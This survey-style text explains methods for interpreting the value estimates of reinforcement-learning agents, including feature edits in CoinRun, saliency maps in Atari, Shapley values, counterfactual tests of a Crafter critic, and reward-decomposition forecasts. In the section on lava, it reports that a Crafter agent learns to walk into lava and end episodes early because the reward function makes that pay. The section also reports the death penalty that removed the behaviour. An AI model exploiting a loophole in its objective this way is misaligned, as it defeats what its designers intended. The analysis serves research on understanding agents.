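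The last row of the table shows how much the feature contributes to the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that invisible saws caused. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before it damaged other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface missed, so an attribution map that looks complete can leave out half of what the network uses.

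The researchers counted failures and didn't report how the edits changed the value estimate, so these results are about behaviour. The actor and critic share the edited layer, so the critic probably lost the same information. But the failure rates can't confirm that a buzzsaw lowers the estimate by the amount the attribution assigns to it.

### Training on fewer levels

The features were interpretable only when the agent had trained on many levels. When the researchers trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. Raileanu and Fergus later found the same smooth rise in agents trained on 200 levels and also attributed it to memorisation.

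To see how general this was, the researchers trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently scored eight features per agent on whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the scores are also averaged over the two raters.

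| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the difference didn't show in their training performance. The researchers explain it with what they call the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features for some aspect of a game, such as its objects, when, and only when, that aspect varies enough during training. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the researchers could interpret the network's object features. But the game has only a few low-level visual patterns, and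 the early layers seemed mostly to have memorised colour combinations.

The trend is large, but the ratings behind it are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater gave a score of 53% and the other gave 9%. The raters weren't told the number of levels but could partly infer it from how smooth the value curves were, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The finding still matters for anyone using attribution to interpret a value estimate, because the method worked best on networks that had learned to play new levels. On a network that has memorised its levels, an attribution map may accurately describe a value estimate that has little to do with saws and coins.

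### Blurring parts of the screen

Another approach is to alter the picture rather than the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's outputs changed. A map of these changes across the screen is called a saliency map. Their agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic method older than PPO, and had a memory that carried information from earlier frames.

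If I is the current frame, B a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, then the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

The aim is to remove information without adding any. A grey square would also hide the ball in Pong, but it would introduce edges and a colour of its own, to which the network might react. The saliency of the spot for the critic is half the squared change in the value estimate:

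S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

For the actor, the measure is the squared change in the numbers from which the network computes its action probabilities. Repeating the measurement at spots five pixels apart across the frame gives one map for the critic and another for the actor.

Squaring the change removes its sign, so the map shows that the estimate depends on a region but not whether the region raises or lowers it. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so a blur that changes the estimate by 0.2 scores four times as high as one that changes it by 0.1. Integrated gradients keeps the sign but requires access to the network's internals, while blurring needs only the outputs.

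The regions most salient for the actor were generally very different from those most salient for the critic. In Space Invaders, an alien became salient first for the actor, while the agent was lining up its shot, and then for the critic as the reward approached. In Breakout, a strong agent digs a tunnel through the side of the brick wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. The critic's saliency map was nearly blank before the tunnelling began, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. During training, the critic's saliency in Breakout became concentrated in the upper left corner, while the actor's settled on the ball and paddle. This fits their tasks, since the actor has to return the ball and the critic has to predict how many bricks will fall.

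Greydanus and colleagues checked the method on agents they had trained to rely on a known part of the screen. They added pixels encoding an expert agent's action to the top of the screen and trained networks to predict that action. Control networks got random pixels instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them. This is good evidence that blurring can find a region on which an agent's actions depend heavily, but it doesn't test the critic's maps or any explanation of why a region matters.

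The maps are harder to interpret for agents with memory, because the method blurs only the current frame. In Pong, the actor's map showed almost nothing but the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. But the network may also have kept the ball's position and speed in memory, in which case blurring one frame would remove very little of its information about the ball. A blank region on the map of a network with memory therefore doesn't mean that the forecast doesn't depend on what is there.

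### Explanations that nobody tested

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent was doing, and only three came with any further experiment. One of the three concerned an agent that seemed to have memorised its route in Ms. Pac-Man. When the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, the agent left it there. Atrey and colleagues list eight claims by Greydanus and colleagues, including the one about the critic and the targeted alien, and found no direct test of any of them.

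Some claims could hardly be tested at all. One paper explained a saliency map from Seaquest by saying that the agent had misunderstood a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that this was false. They also object to the way the maps are made. Blurring or masking pixels produces pictures that the game itself would never draw, and a network's response to them may say little about how it treats real screens. (Integrated gradients has a similar weakness, since the scaled-down activations along its path may not correspond to any screen.)

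"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested three popular kinds of saliency map by altering the games themselves. In Breakout, a tunnel in the wall was highly salient, but the saliency didn't move with the tunnel when the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks. This weakens the interpretation that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. When the researchers froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse by differing amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar also showed no consistent relationship between how close enemies were and how salient they were, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached. Moving the enemies by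 hand had almost no effect on their saliency.

The saliency map in the Breakout result may have been misleading, or it may have correctly shown where the network was sensitive, if the network had learned to value a gap at one particular place in the wall. Greydanus and colleagues' agent also tunnelled at the far left. If the map was right, the mistake was to describe that place with the general word "tunnel". The map alone was not enough to determine what the network had learned, which is why Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them.

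The weight edits in CoinRun largely meet this demand. The claim that the agent uses a buzzsaw-detecting feature to avoid buzzsaws led to a falsifiable prediction, which the researchers tested on 10,000 levels, with the other causes of failure as a control. Few of the claims in the survey had comparable support. But the edits support only the claims about what two features do. The explanations of the yellow-brown shape and of single lost levels are still interpretations of maps, and testing them would require changing the particular screen and computing the estimate again.

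Later comparisons have not always adopted this standard. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents on CoinRun: DQN, PPO and three curiosity-driven agents that also earn an internal reward for encountering something new. Pandev used two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, to make heatmaps at five points in training. The curiosity-driven agents' heatmaps covered more of the screen, up to 37.6% against 28.1% for DQN, and Pandev concludes that curiosity leads to broader and better structured attention. However, the agents trained on only 10 levels for a million steps, and the earlier CoinRun researchers found few readable features even with 100 levels. Covering more of the screen also isn't obviously better, and the paper describes DQN's heatmaps as narrow in one place and diffuse in another.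 The analysis doesn't separate the value estimate from the policy and includes no interventions, so it adds little to what is known about anticipated reward.

### What Shapley values explain

Shapley values, which come from game theory, approach attribution from the properties a fair division should have. The method treats the features of a state as players who join a team one at a time. A feature's share is the change in the output when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

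φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C is the set of features that joined before feature i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. This is the only division that meets a short list of conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the whole difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing, and two features that always contribute equally must get equal shares.

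Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, asked what these shares mean when the output is a value estimate. In one example, the agent is on a grid of four squares where the best move is always north. Moving north is worth 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones, which are closer to the goal. Someone who doesn't know where the agent is would forecast the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the forecast to 8, whether or not the column is already known, so the row gets a share of −0.5 and the column gets 0.

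But hiding the row from the agent would not reduce its reward, because it would still go north and collect 8. The share of −0.5 describes the forecast, not how well the agent does. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the forecast is always 0 and every square gets a share of 0, even the two that show the player where it must block. Beechey and colleagues conclude that Shapley values for a value function explain its predictions, but not the agent's behaviour or performance.

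Studies of anticipated reward aim to explain the predictor, so this limits their conclusions but is no reason to avoid the method. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) extend their work in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, where they explain behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately, with a different calculation for each. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, work on outcomes. They look for the parts of the screen that an agent needs to keep receiving the same reward, because slightly different actions can amount to the same behaviour. For example, steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same car. Their maps could leave out an object that strongly affects the value estimate but not the reward the agent later receives.

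Someone computing Shapley values also has to decide what the output is when a feature is unknown. The marginal approach fills in the missing features at random from other states, ignoring which features go together. The conditional approach fills them in only from states that match the known features. This choice can change the shares given to the coin and the wall. Suppose the two always appear together, on half of all screens. On a screen that shows both, the marginal shares are +1.5% and −0.5% for the network that adds 3% for the coin and subtracts 1% for the wall, and +0.5% and +0.5% for the network that adds 1% for each. The conditional shares are +0.5% and +0.5% for both networks, because anyone who sees one object knows the other is there.

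The marginal version shows how the network calculates, but it requires feeding the network screens with a coin and no wall, which the game never produces. The conditional version uses only realistic screens and gives the same result for both networks. It can also assign credit to an object that has no effect on the network's output, as long as the object tends to appear with one that does. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional version because they consider a network's output on impossible states uninterpretable. But a researcher needs the marginal version, or some other way of separating the two objects, to find out which calculation a particular critic has learned.

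The other obstacle is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. The 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board have 65,536 subsets, and the number of subsets of a CoinRun screen's 4,096 pixels has more than 1,200 digits. Treating whole objects as features would help, since ten objects have only 1,024 subsets, and Beechey and colleagues suggest grouping features this way. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) proposes a faster approximation called FastSVERL, which is also meant to keep up with an agent whose behaviour is still changing.

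## Changing the game state to test what the estimate depends on

Researchers can use counterfactual tests to check whether a value estimate depends on the features that attribution identifies. Naderi and colleagues ran a series of these tests on the critic of a PPO agent in Crafter and concluded that the critic had learned a model of the game's world.

### The agent and the expected orderings

The agent played Craftax-Classic, a copy of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster than the original. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Craftax*. The network received 1,345 numbers rather than an image. These numbers describe the 7 × 9 squares around the player, the inventory, and the player's health, food, water and energy, so removing a diamond only means changing a few of them. The network has no memory, and its input doesn't include the achievements the agent has already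 unlocked.

Training ran for 100 billion steps. Naderi and colleagues examined the network saved after 10 billion, when gains from further training had begun to shrink, and ran it for 10,000 new episodes, or about 9.4 million steps. The agent unlocked most achievements in nearly every episode, but it collected a diamond in only 35.0% of them and ate a ripe plant in roughly a fifth. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory on the same game, using ten random seeds, and those agents struggled with the same two achievements.

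To test the critic, Naderi and colleagues make several edited versions of a state and use their knowledge of the game to decide which should have higher values. They call this the expected ordering. The success rate is the share of states for which the critic's estimates follow this ordering.

| Edit | The critic passes if | Sample | Success rate | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the inventories of an early and a late state | The late inventory lowers both estimates | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25% |
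| Remove the iron pickaxe, the diamond or both | The state with both has the highest of four estimates | 3,483 states | 95.61% | 25% |
| Remove the stone pickaxe, the iron or both | The state with both has the highest of four estimates | 6,567 states | 87.67% | 25% |
| Make a ripe plant unripe | The ripe plant has the higher estimate | 1,883 states | 99.31% | 50% |
| Remove water at high and low health and thirst | Water adds most when health and water level are both low | 9,473 states | 82.25% | 23% |
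| Remove cows at high and low health and hunger | Cows add most when health and food level are both low | 9,692 states | 83.24% | 23% |

The last column gives the success rate of a critic that orders the versions at random. In the diamond and iron tests, each of the four versions is equally likely to come first. The inventory test consists of two comparisons with a 50% chance each. In the water and food tests, the correct difference has to be the largest of the four and greater than zero, which happens with probability (1 − 1/16) / 4, or about 23%. A critic that didn't respond to the edits would score 0%, because ties count as failures.

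All six results are far above these levels, and the samples are large enough to rule out luck. For diamonds, the 95% confidence interval runs from 94.92% to 96.27%. But the intervals only account for variation between episodes played by the same agent. Naderi and colleagues trained this agent with a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the rates would change if they trained it again. Random ordering is also easy to beat, since a critic that used a few simple heuristics could do much better without having learned any of the game's rules.

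### Why the estimate falls towards zero

In the episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the value estimate starts high, drops quickly and then stays near zero. By step 300, the agent has unlocked almost everything except the diamond. The estimate rises again briefly when the agent finds a diamond around step 610.

A correct forecast would have roughly this shape, because each achievement gives a reward only once per episode and the agent has less left to earn as it unlocks more. Discounting also reduces the value of the remaining rewards, so even a diamond that the agent is certain to mine in 300 steps adds only about 0.05 to the estimate.

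The critic's input doesn't include which achievements the agent has unlocked, so it has to rely on some other sign of progress. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it used the inventory. They started with an empty inventory and added wood, then a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, and the estimate generally went down. In a larger test, they took one state from 20% and one from 80% of the way through each episode and swapped their 12 inventory entries. The late inventory gave the lower estimate in both states in 8,906 of 10,000 pairs, or 89.96% of the 9,900 pairs whose inventories differed.

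This ordering doesn't follow from the rules of the game, however. The swap gives the player tools without unlocking any achievements. A player who starts with an iron pickaxe can still earn the reward for making one and can mine a diamond much sooner, so a skilled player's return should go up. The critic's estimate goes down because, during training, an agent with an iron pickaxe had already collected most of the available rewards. The result is good evidence that the critic relies on a correlation between inventory and progress, which Naderi and colleagues call a heuristic. The lower estimate could be correct for this agent if the agent doesn't make tools it already has.

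### Diamonds, iron and ripe plants

The diamond test is closer to a test of the rules, because only a player with an iron pickaxe can mine a diamond. For each episode in which the agent succeeded, Naderi and colleagues took the state just before it mined its first diamond. They then compared all four combinations of having or not having the pickaxe and the diamond. To remove the diamond, they replaced every visible diamond with stone. They excluded 21 states in which the player had the materials for another iron pickaxe, because removing the pickaxe in those states could raise the estimate. The critic might predict one reward for making the pickaxe and another for mining the diamond. The iron test worked in the same way, but they excluded 3,281 of 9,848 states because the materials for a stone pickaxe are common.

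In 95.61% of the diamond states, the critic's estimate was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. A critic could produce this result even if the value it gave the diamond didn't depend on the pickaxe.

| Critic | Neither | Diamond only | Pickaxe only | Both | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for a pickaxe | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Adds 0.5 for a diamond, subtracts 0.2 for a pickaxe | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
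| Subtracts 0.2 for a pickaxe, adds 0.8 for a diamond only if there is a pickaxe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |

A critic that adds a fixed amount for each object passes, even though a diamond raises its estimate just as much without a pickaxe. The real critic is probably different, because the inventory tests suggest that more advanced tools usually lower its estimate. If the iron pickaxe also lowers it in these states, the critic can pass only if a diamond raises the estimate more when the player has the pickaxe. Comparing how much the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe would test this directly. The expected ordering doesn't include this comparison, although it requires only the same four estimates.

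To compare plants, Naderi and colleagues changed only the square in front of the player. The estimate was higher with a ripe plant there than with an unripe one in 1,870 of 1,883 states, by an average of 0.652. They would have gotten the same count whether the differences were 0.001 or 1, so the average is useful for showing their size. The true difference should be somewhat less than 1, since the agent may still eat the unripe plant later.

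Stone is an imperfect substitute for diamonds and iron. The researchers chose it because it also blocks the square, but the player can mine it, so the edit adds one resource while removing another. All the diamond, iron and plant states come from the moment before a success. They therefore show how the critic responds to something within reach, but not whether its estimate differs between a reachable diamond on the other side of the screen and an unreachable one.

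### Water and food when the player needs them

For the water test, Naderi and colleagues chose states in which water was visible and the agent drank five steps later. They set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or replaced it with grass. This gives eight versions of each state and four differences of the form

Δ(health, water level) = V(with visible water) − V(without visible water).

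The critic passes if Δ(2, 0) is positive and larger than the other three. The food test did the same with cows.

The estimate responded very reliably to thirst and hunger. At low health, water added more to the estimate when the player was thirsty than when it wasn't in 98.47% of the states, and cows added more when the player was hungry in 99.82%. The estimate responded less reliably to health. Water added more to a thirsty player's estimate at low health than at full health in 85.63% of the states, and cows added more to a hungry player's in 83.53%.

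However, the rules don't clearly imply that water should be worth more at low health. Suppose health is the only remaining source of reward and the player will die without water. At health 2, a player with water can regain seven points, and a player without it loses two. At health 9, a player with water stays at 9, and a player without it loses all nine points. In both cases the difference is 0.9 in reward before discounting. Whether water is worth more at low health then depends on how quickly the points change and on which achievements an earlier death would prevent. Some of the critic's failures on this test may therefore be correct forecasts.

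### Edited states that never occur in play

A network may also respond strangely to an edited state because it saw nothing similar during training. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish states an agent normally visits, states it could reach by playing differently, and states that no way of playing could reach. They built a version of the maze game Amidar with an editable board. When they filled in one extra line segment at the start, their DQN agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, although the change left it at least as close to finishing the level.

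That agent always started from the same position, while Crafter creates a new world for every episode, so the Crafter critic was probably trained on a wider range of combinations. But the inventory swap can produce very unusual states, such as a player deep inside a mountain with no tools, or one with iron tools who has barely started. The critic's estimates for these states might follow or violate the expected ordering for reasons unrelated to the rules.

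Witty and colleagues also suggest measuring the error of the value estimate in unreachable states. Researchers should be able to do this in Craftax-Classic by running rollouts from edited states, because the program stores the complete game state in a single editable object. They could then order the states by measured return instead of relying on the experts' ordering, and check whether the differences between estimates are the right size. In the inventory test, for example, the rollouts would show whether the iron tools really reduce this agent's return.

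### Why the agent walks into lava

In 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes, the player died by walking into lava. Just before this, the value estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases. The player had full health in 57.2% of cases, but in 99.2% its food, water or energy was at 2 or below, so it would probably have started losing health soon.

The estimate can be negative because health losses bring negative rewards. When there are no achievements left to earn, all remaining rewards come from changes in health, and a player at full health has to lose a point before it can regain one. Losing a point at step 10 and regaining it at step 30 is worth

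−0.1 × 0.99⁹ + 0.1 × 0.99²⁹ ≈ −0.017.

The two rewards would cancel out without discounting, but the loss comes first, so it counts for more. Starving is much worse, since a player who loses one health point every ten steps until all nine are gone gets a return of about −0.57. Walking into lava ends the episode with no negative reward, so its return is 0.

PPO can learn to do this without planning. If the estimate is −0.05 and the player steps into lava, the TD error is 0 + 0 − (−0.05) = +0.05, and training makes the step more likely in similar states.

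Naderi and colleagues describe this under the heading "Depression causes Suicide" and call states with negative estimates "depressed states". They compare the agent to people who have achieved everything they wanted, and conclude that agents need a deeper meaning than collecting reward. "Depressed" is harmless as a name for a negative estimate, but it adds nothing to the explanation, which is that the agent gets a higher return under this reward function by ending the episode early.

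*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, proves a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises expected reward. For this agent, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still earn something, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The late game in Crafter is close to the second case when the player has full health. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because Crafter also has positive rewards and a PPO agent doesn't maximise its return perfectly, but it shows that the sign of the remaining reward is enough to produce the behaviour.

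Lava ended 78.0% of the episodes with a diamond, but also 64.2% of those without one, in which the agent still had at least one achievement left. The same arithmetic can explain the second figure. A 35% chance of mining a diamond 300 steps from now adds about 0.017 to the value, and losing and then regaining a single health point would cancel that out.

To stop the agent from ending episodes this way, Naderi and colleagues trained a new one with a penalty of −2 for every death, including death by lava. The new agent did not deliberately walk into lava and was significantly better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. With the penalty, dying immediately reduces the return by 2, while dying 100 steps later reduces it by only 0.73 after discounting, so the agent does better by staying alive. The behaviour changed with the reward, as the plain reading predicts.

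The learning rate schedule may also explain some of the improvement on diamonds and plants, if Naderi and colleagues compared the new agent with the original one after 10 billion steps. The original training run reduced its learning rate gradually over 100 billion steps, while the new one did so over 10 billion. Matthews and colleagues saw the reward rise faster towards the end of both short and long training runs on the full version of Craftax, and attributed this to the learning rate.

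The lava loophole may not exist in the original Crafter. Hafner lists falling into lava as one of the ways a player's health can reach zero, and each lost health point reduces the reward by 0.1, so walking into lava at full health should reduce it by 0.9. But EnvPool's *Craftax*, which documents another copy of the game, lists lava in Craftax-Classic separately from death. This change seems to have removed the penalty for dying in lava, perhaps by accident.

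The 71.84% figure is harder to interpret than the effect of the penalty. Late in an episode the estimate is nearly always close to zero, so small errors can make it negative. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of negative estimates in similar states where the player stayed alive. A perfect critic would output exactly 0 if the agent were certain to enter the lava on the next step. Once trained, the agent acts without its critic, so a negative estimate can't directly cause the player to walk into lava.

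### Whether the critic contains a world model

Naderi and colleagues argue that the critic must have learned an implicit world model, meaning that it learned how the environment works as a by-product of learning to predict reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for anything from learned simulators to video generators, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model. The Crafter results are good evidence for a world model if the term covers any internal structure that reflects some of the game's rules, but much weaker evidence if a world model has to predict the next state.

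A correct value function may not determine which state an action leads to. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single goal, where the optimal value of a square is γᵈ and d is its distance from the goal. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values can show that a move brings the agent closer to the goal without showing which square it reaches. Random transitions add another ambiguity. If the average value after an action is 0.5, the action may always lead to a state worth 0.5, or it may lead half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to one worth 0.

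Under some conditions, though, values do determine the dynamics. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, shows that rearranging the Bellman equation can recover them from a value function that has finished learning. If neither the game nor the policy involves chance, the value of the next state has to be

V(s′) = (V(s) − r) / γ,

and if only one state has this value, it must be the next one. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite game without chance, a single goal is usually enough to recover the dynamics from the agent's action values. With chance, their general guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states.

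Another method keeps an agent's action values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the game until it satisfies the Bellman equation. In a small game with four rooms and no randomness, one goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly. A version with random wind took 4 goals, and one with random teleporting took 20. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the method recovered a model from an agent trained on only four target positions. The model was accurate enough to plan how to reach particular speeds, which the agent had never trained to do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent whose policy performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

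The Crafter agent's critic might contain a predictive model, but neither theorem guarantees it. The agent trained on one reward function, in a game where creatures move at random, and its critic outputs a single value per state instead of one per action. Researchers can't direct the agent to pursue one achievement at a time and get a separate forecast for each.

The expected orderings can't show whether the critic has information about what will happen in the game either, because they only test how much reward it forecasts. A network that raises its estimate whenever the player is facing a diamond and has an iron pickaxe would pass the diamond test, even if it had no information about what happens afterwards to the diamond, the inventory or the rest of the map. The critic's development during training fits this simpler explanation. Its success rate on an ordering was noisy before the agent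 had collected the achievement, and rose when the agent began to succeed at it. Still, the critic's response to water depends on both thirst and health, so it has learned at least some of the conditions under which things in the game lead to reward.

A better test could use the 21 states that Naderi and colleagues excluded from the diamond test, in which the player had the materials for another iron pickaxe. If the researchers removed the pickaxe, the player would have to make a new one near a table and a furnace before mining the diamond. A critic that had learned this sequence should give a higher estimate when the table and furnace are nearby, and the furnace should raise the estimate more when there is a diamond to mine afterwards.

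The method already fails for stone. A player needs a wood pickaxe to mine it, but the critic usually gives a lower estimate to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the method, because stone is so common that a targeted edit is hard to design, and the inventory has a stronger effect. They may be right, since a player without a wood pickaxe can apparently still earn the reward for making one. But if correct orderings are evidence that the critic has learned a rule, incorrect ones must be some evidence against it, unless the researchers decide beforehand which resources the test can handle.

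## Which reward is expected, and when

With γ at 0.99, a value estimate of 0.904 is consistent with a certain reward of 1 in ten steps, a 90.4% chance of receiving 1 immediately, or a 9.04% chance of receiving 10 immediately. The critic's output is the same in all three cases, so Naderi and colleagues had to edit Crafter states to find out what their critic's estimate depended on.

Watching what happens next helps a little in telling these cases apart. If a reward is certain and ten steps away, the estimate rises by about 1% per step until the reward arrives. In the other two cases, the outcome is known after one step. Assuming no later rewards, the TD error is +0.096 if a reward of 1 arrives, +9.096 if a reward of 10 arrives, and −0.904 if no reward arrives. But this shows only what happened on one occasion.

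### Working backwards from a value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) concluded that no general method can work backwards from a trained agent's values to the future states those values are based on.

The proof by Yau and colleagues uses a small game without chance or discounting. The agent starts in state s₀, where one action leads to s₁ and the other to s₂. In either state it can then choose a reward of 2 or 1, and the episode ends. Both first actions are worth 2, so the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily, and we can't tell from the value of s₀ whether it will pass through s₁ or s₂. The theorem applies to any environment with more than one optimal policy, and they extend the reasoning to every algorithm that learns values.

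It is difficult to work out which future visits an agent expects from a value alone, because the value is a weighted sum. If the reward depends only on the state and action, Q is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the expected discounted number of future visits multiplied by the reward. In Taxi, a small game with 500 states and six actions, this gives 3,000 unknown visit counts and one known total. Many different sets of counts fit that total, so the inverse problem is ill-posed. Visits that bring no reward don't affect the total at all.

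The example supports a narrower claim than the conclusion. Someone who knows the rules of the game and all its action values can work out what follows either first action, since the agent will take the reward of 2 in both s₁ and s₂. They just can't predict which first action the agent will choose, because the two are tied. Letcher and colleagues' method of recovering a game's dynamics likewise relies on the action values of all states together. But the value of a single state doesn't determine which future rewards it reflects, even if only one policy is optimal, as the three readings of 0.904 show.

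The proof also covers only the Q-values a network outputs, and Yau and colleagues explicitly set aside the internal computations that produce them. A CoinRun critic might represent the distance to the coin and the danger on the way separately in its hidden layers, and combine them only at the end. A probe could then find the distance in the activations even though it can't be recovered from the output, and researchers could change those activations to test whether the value estimate depends on them. The theorem leaves open whether a network keeps the two separate.

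### A record kept during training

Yau and colleagues propose to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, their method stores a table H of expected discounted visits, which they call a belief map. Whenever the agent updates Q, it updates H in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If both H and Q start at zero, multiplying the visits in H by the rewards and adding up the products gives exactly Q after every update, because each update changes both sides of the equation in the same way.

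Running the trained agent many times would also produce a map of future states, but that map would show what the agent does rather than the future states its values are based on. The two differed in blackjack, where Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map gave too much weight to going bust after taking another card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early. In Taxi, the maps for the two best actions in one state showed two different routes of equal value, which the Q-values alone could not have shown.

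The belief map explains the original agent because keeping the record doesn't change what Q learns, but the record has to be kept from the start of training. With deep networks, a second network learns H, and the guarantee no longer holds because neither network starts at zero. Yau and colleagues say the method suits small problems best. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a map with one entry per state.

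### Predicting the next rewards one by one

Predicting future rewards requires far fewer numbers than predicting future states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain an agent through the states it expects and 10 that do so through rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses rewards. Its method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces each Q-value with N + 1 outputs. The first N outputs, q₁ to q_N, each predict the discounted value of one of the next N rewards, and q_rest predicts the discounted total of all later rewards. The outputs add up to the usual Q-value.

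In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The discounted reward forecast at each time step is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down. Both routes give four points in total, so down has the higher value only because its rewards start earlier.

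To train these outputs, the method shifts the next state's forecasts along by one place, because a reward ten steps from now is nine steps from the next state. The loss is

L = [ (q₁ − r)² + Σ (qᵢ − γq′ᵢ₋₁)² + (q_rest − γ(q′_N + q′_rest))² ] / (N + 1)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to N, and q′ stands for the outputs in the next state for the action with the highest total there. The targets add up to r plus γ times the next state's total, which is DQN's ordinary target. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the total alone, but the outputs didn't converge to the right forecasts. This makes sense, because every split with the same total has the same loss.

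Finished DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man each served as the teacher for a new network with the extra outputs. The new network first learned from a million steps of the teacher's stored experience and then played for four million steps itself, with an additional loss that kept its choices close to the teacher's. In one run per game with N at 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. Training was about 10% slower, and larger values of N didn't reduce the scores.

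The decomposition reduces performance only slightly, but it explains only the retrained agent. The original network still outputs only totals. The retrained agent's totals came close to the original's, but the two could still expect different rewards, or expect them at different times. The evaluation covers scores and totals, and doesn't compare the forecast for each step with the reward that arrived.

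### Timing, confidence and attention in Atari

In their examples, Towers and colleagues used agents that forecast rewards over the next 40 steps. For one Space Invaders screen, the forecast shows a reward every eight or nine steps. The peaks at steps 6 and 15 are sharp, the next is spread over steps 23 and 24, and the fourth extends from step 30 to step 40. In Ms. Pac-Man, the forecast shows a reward about every three steps, and the peaks stay sharp for roughly 25 steps. One Seaquest forecast is much vaguer, with low values centred on step 5.

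Training clips the rewards, so the reward at any step in these examples is either 0 or 1. An expected reward of 0.8 therefore means an 80% probability of receiving a reward, which Towers and colleagues call the agent's confidence. Randomness in the game and in the agent's own actions lowers this probability, and poor training could too. Towers and colleagues do not determine which of these makes the forecast in Seaquest vague.

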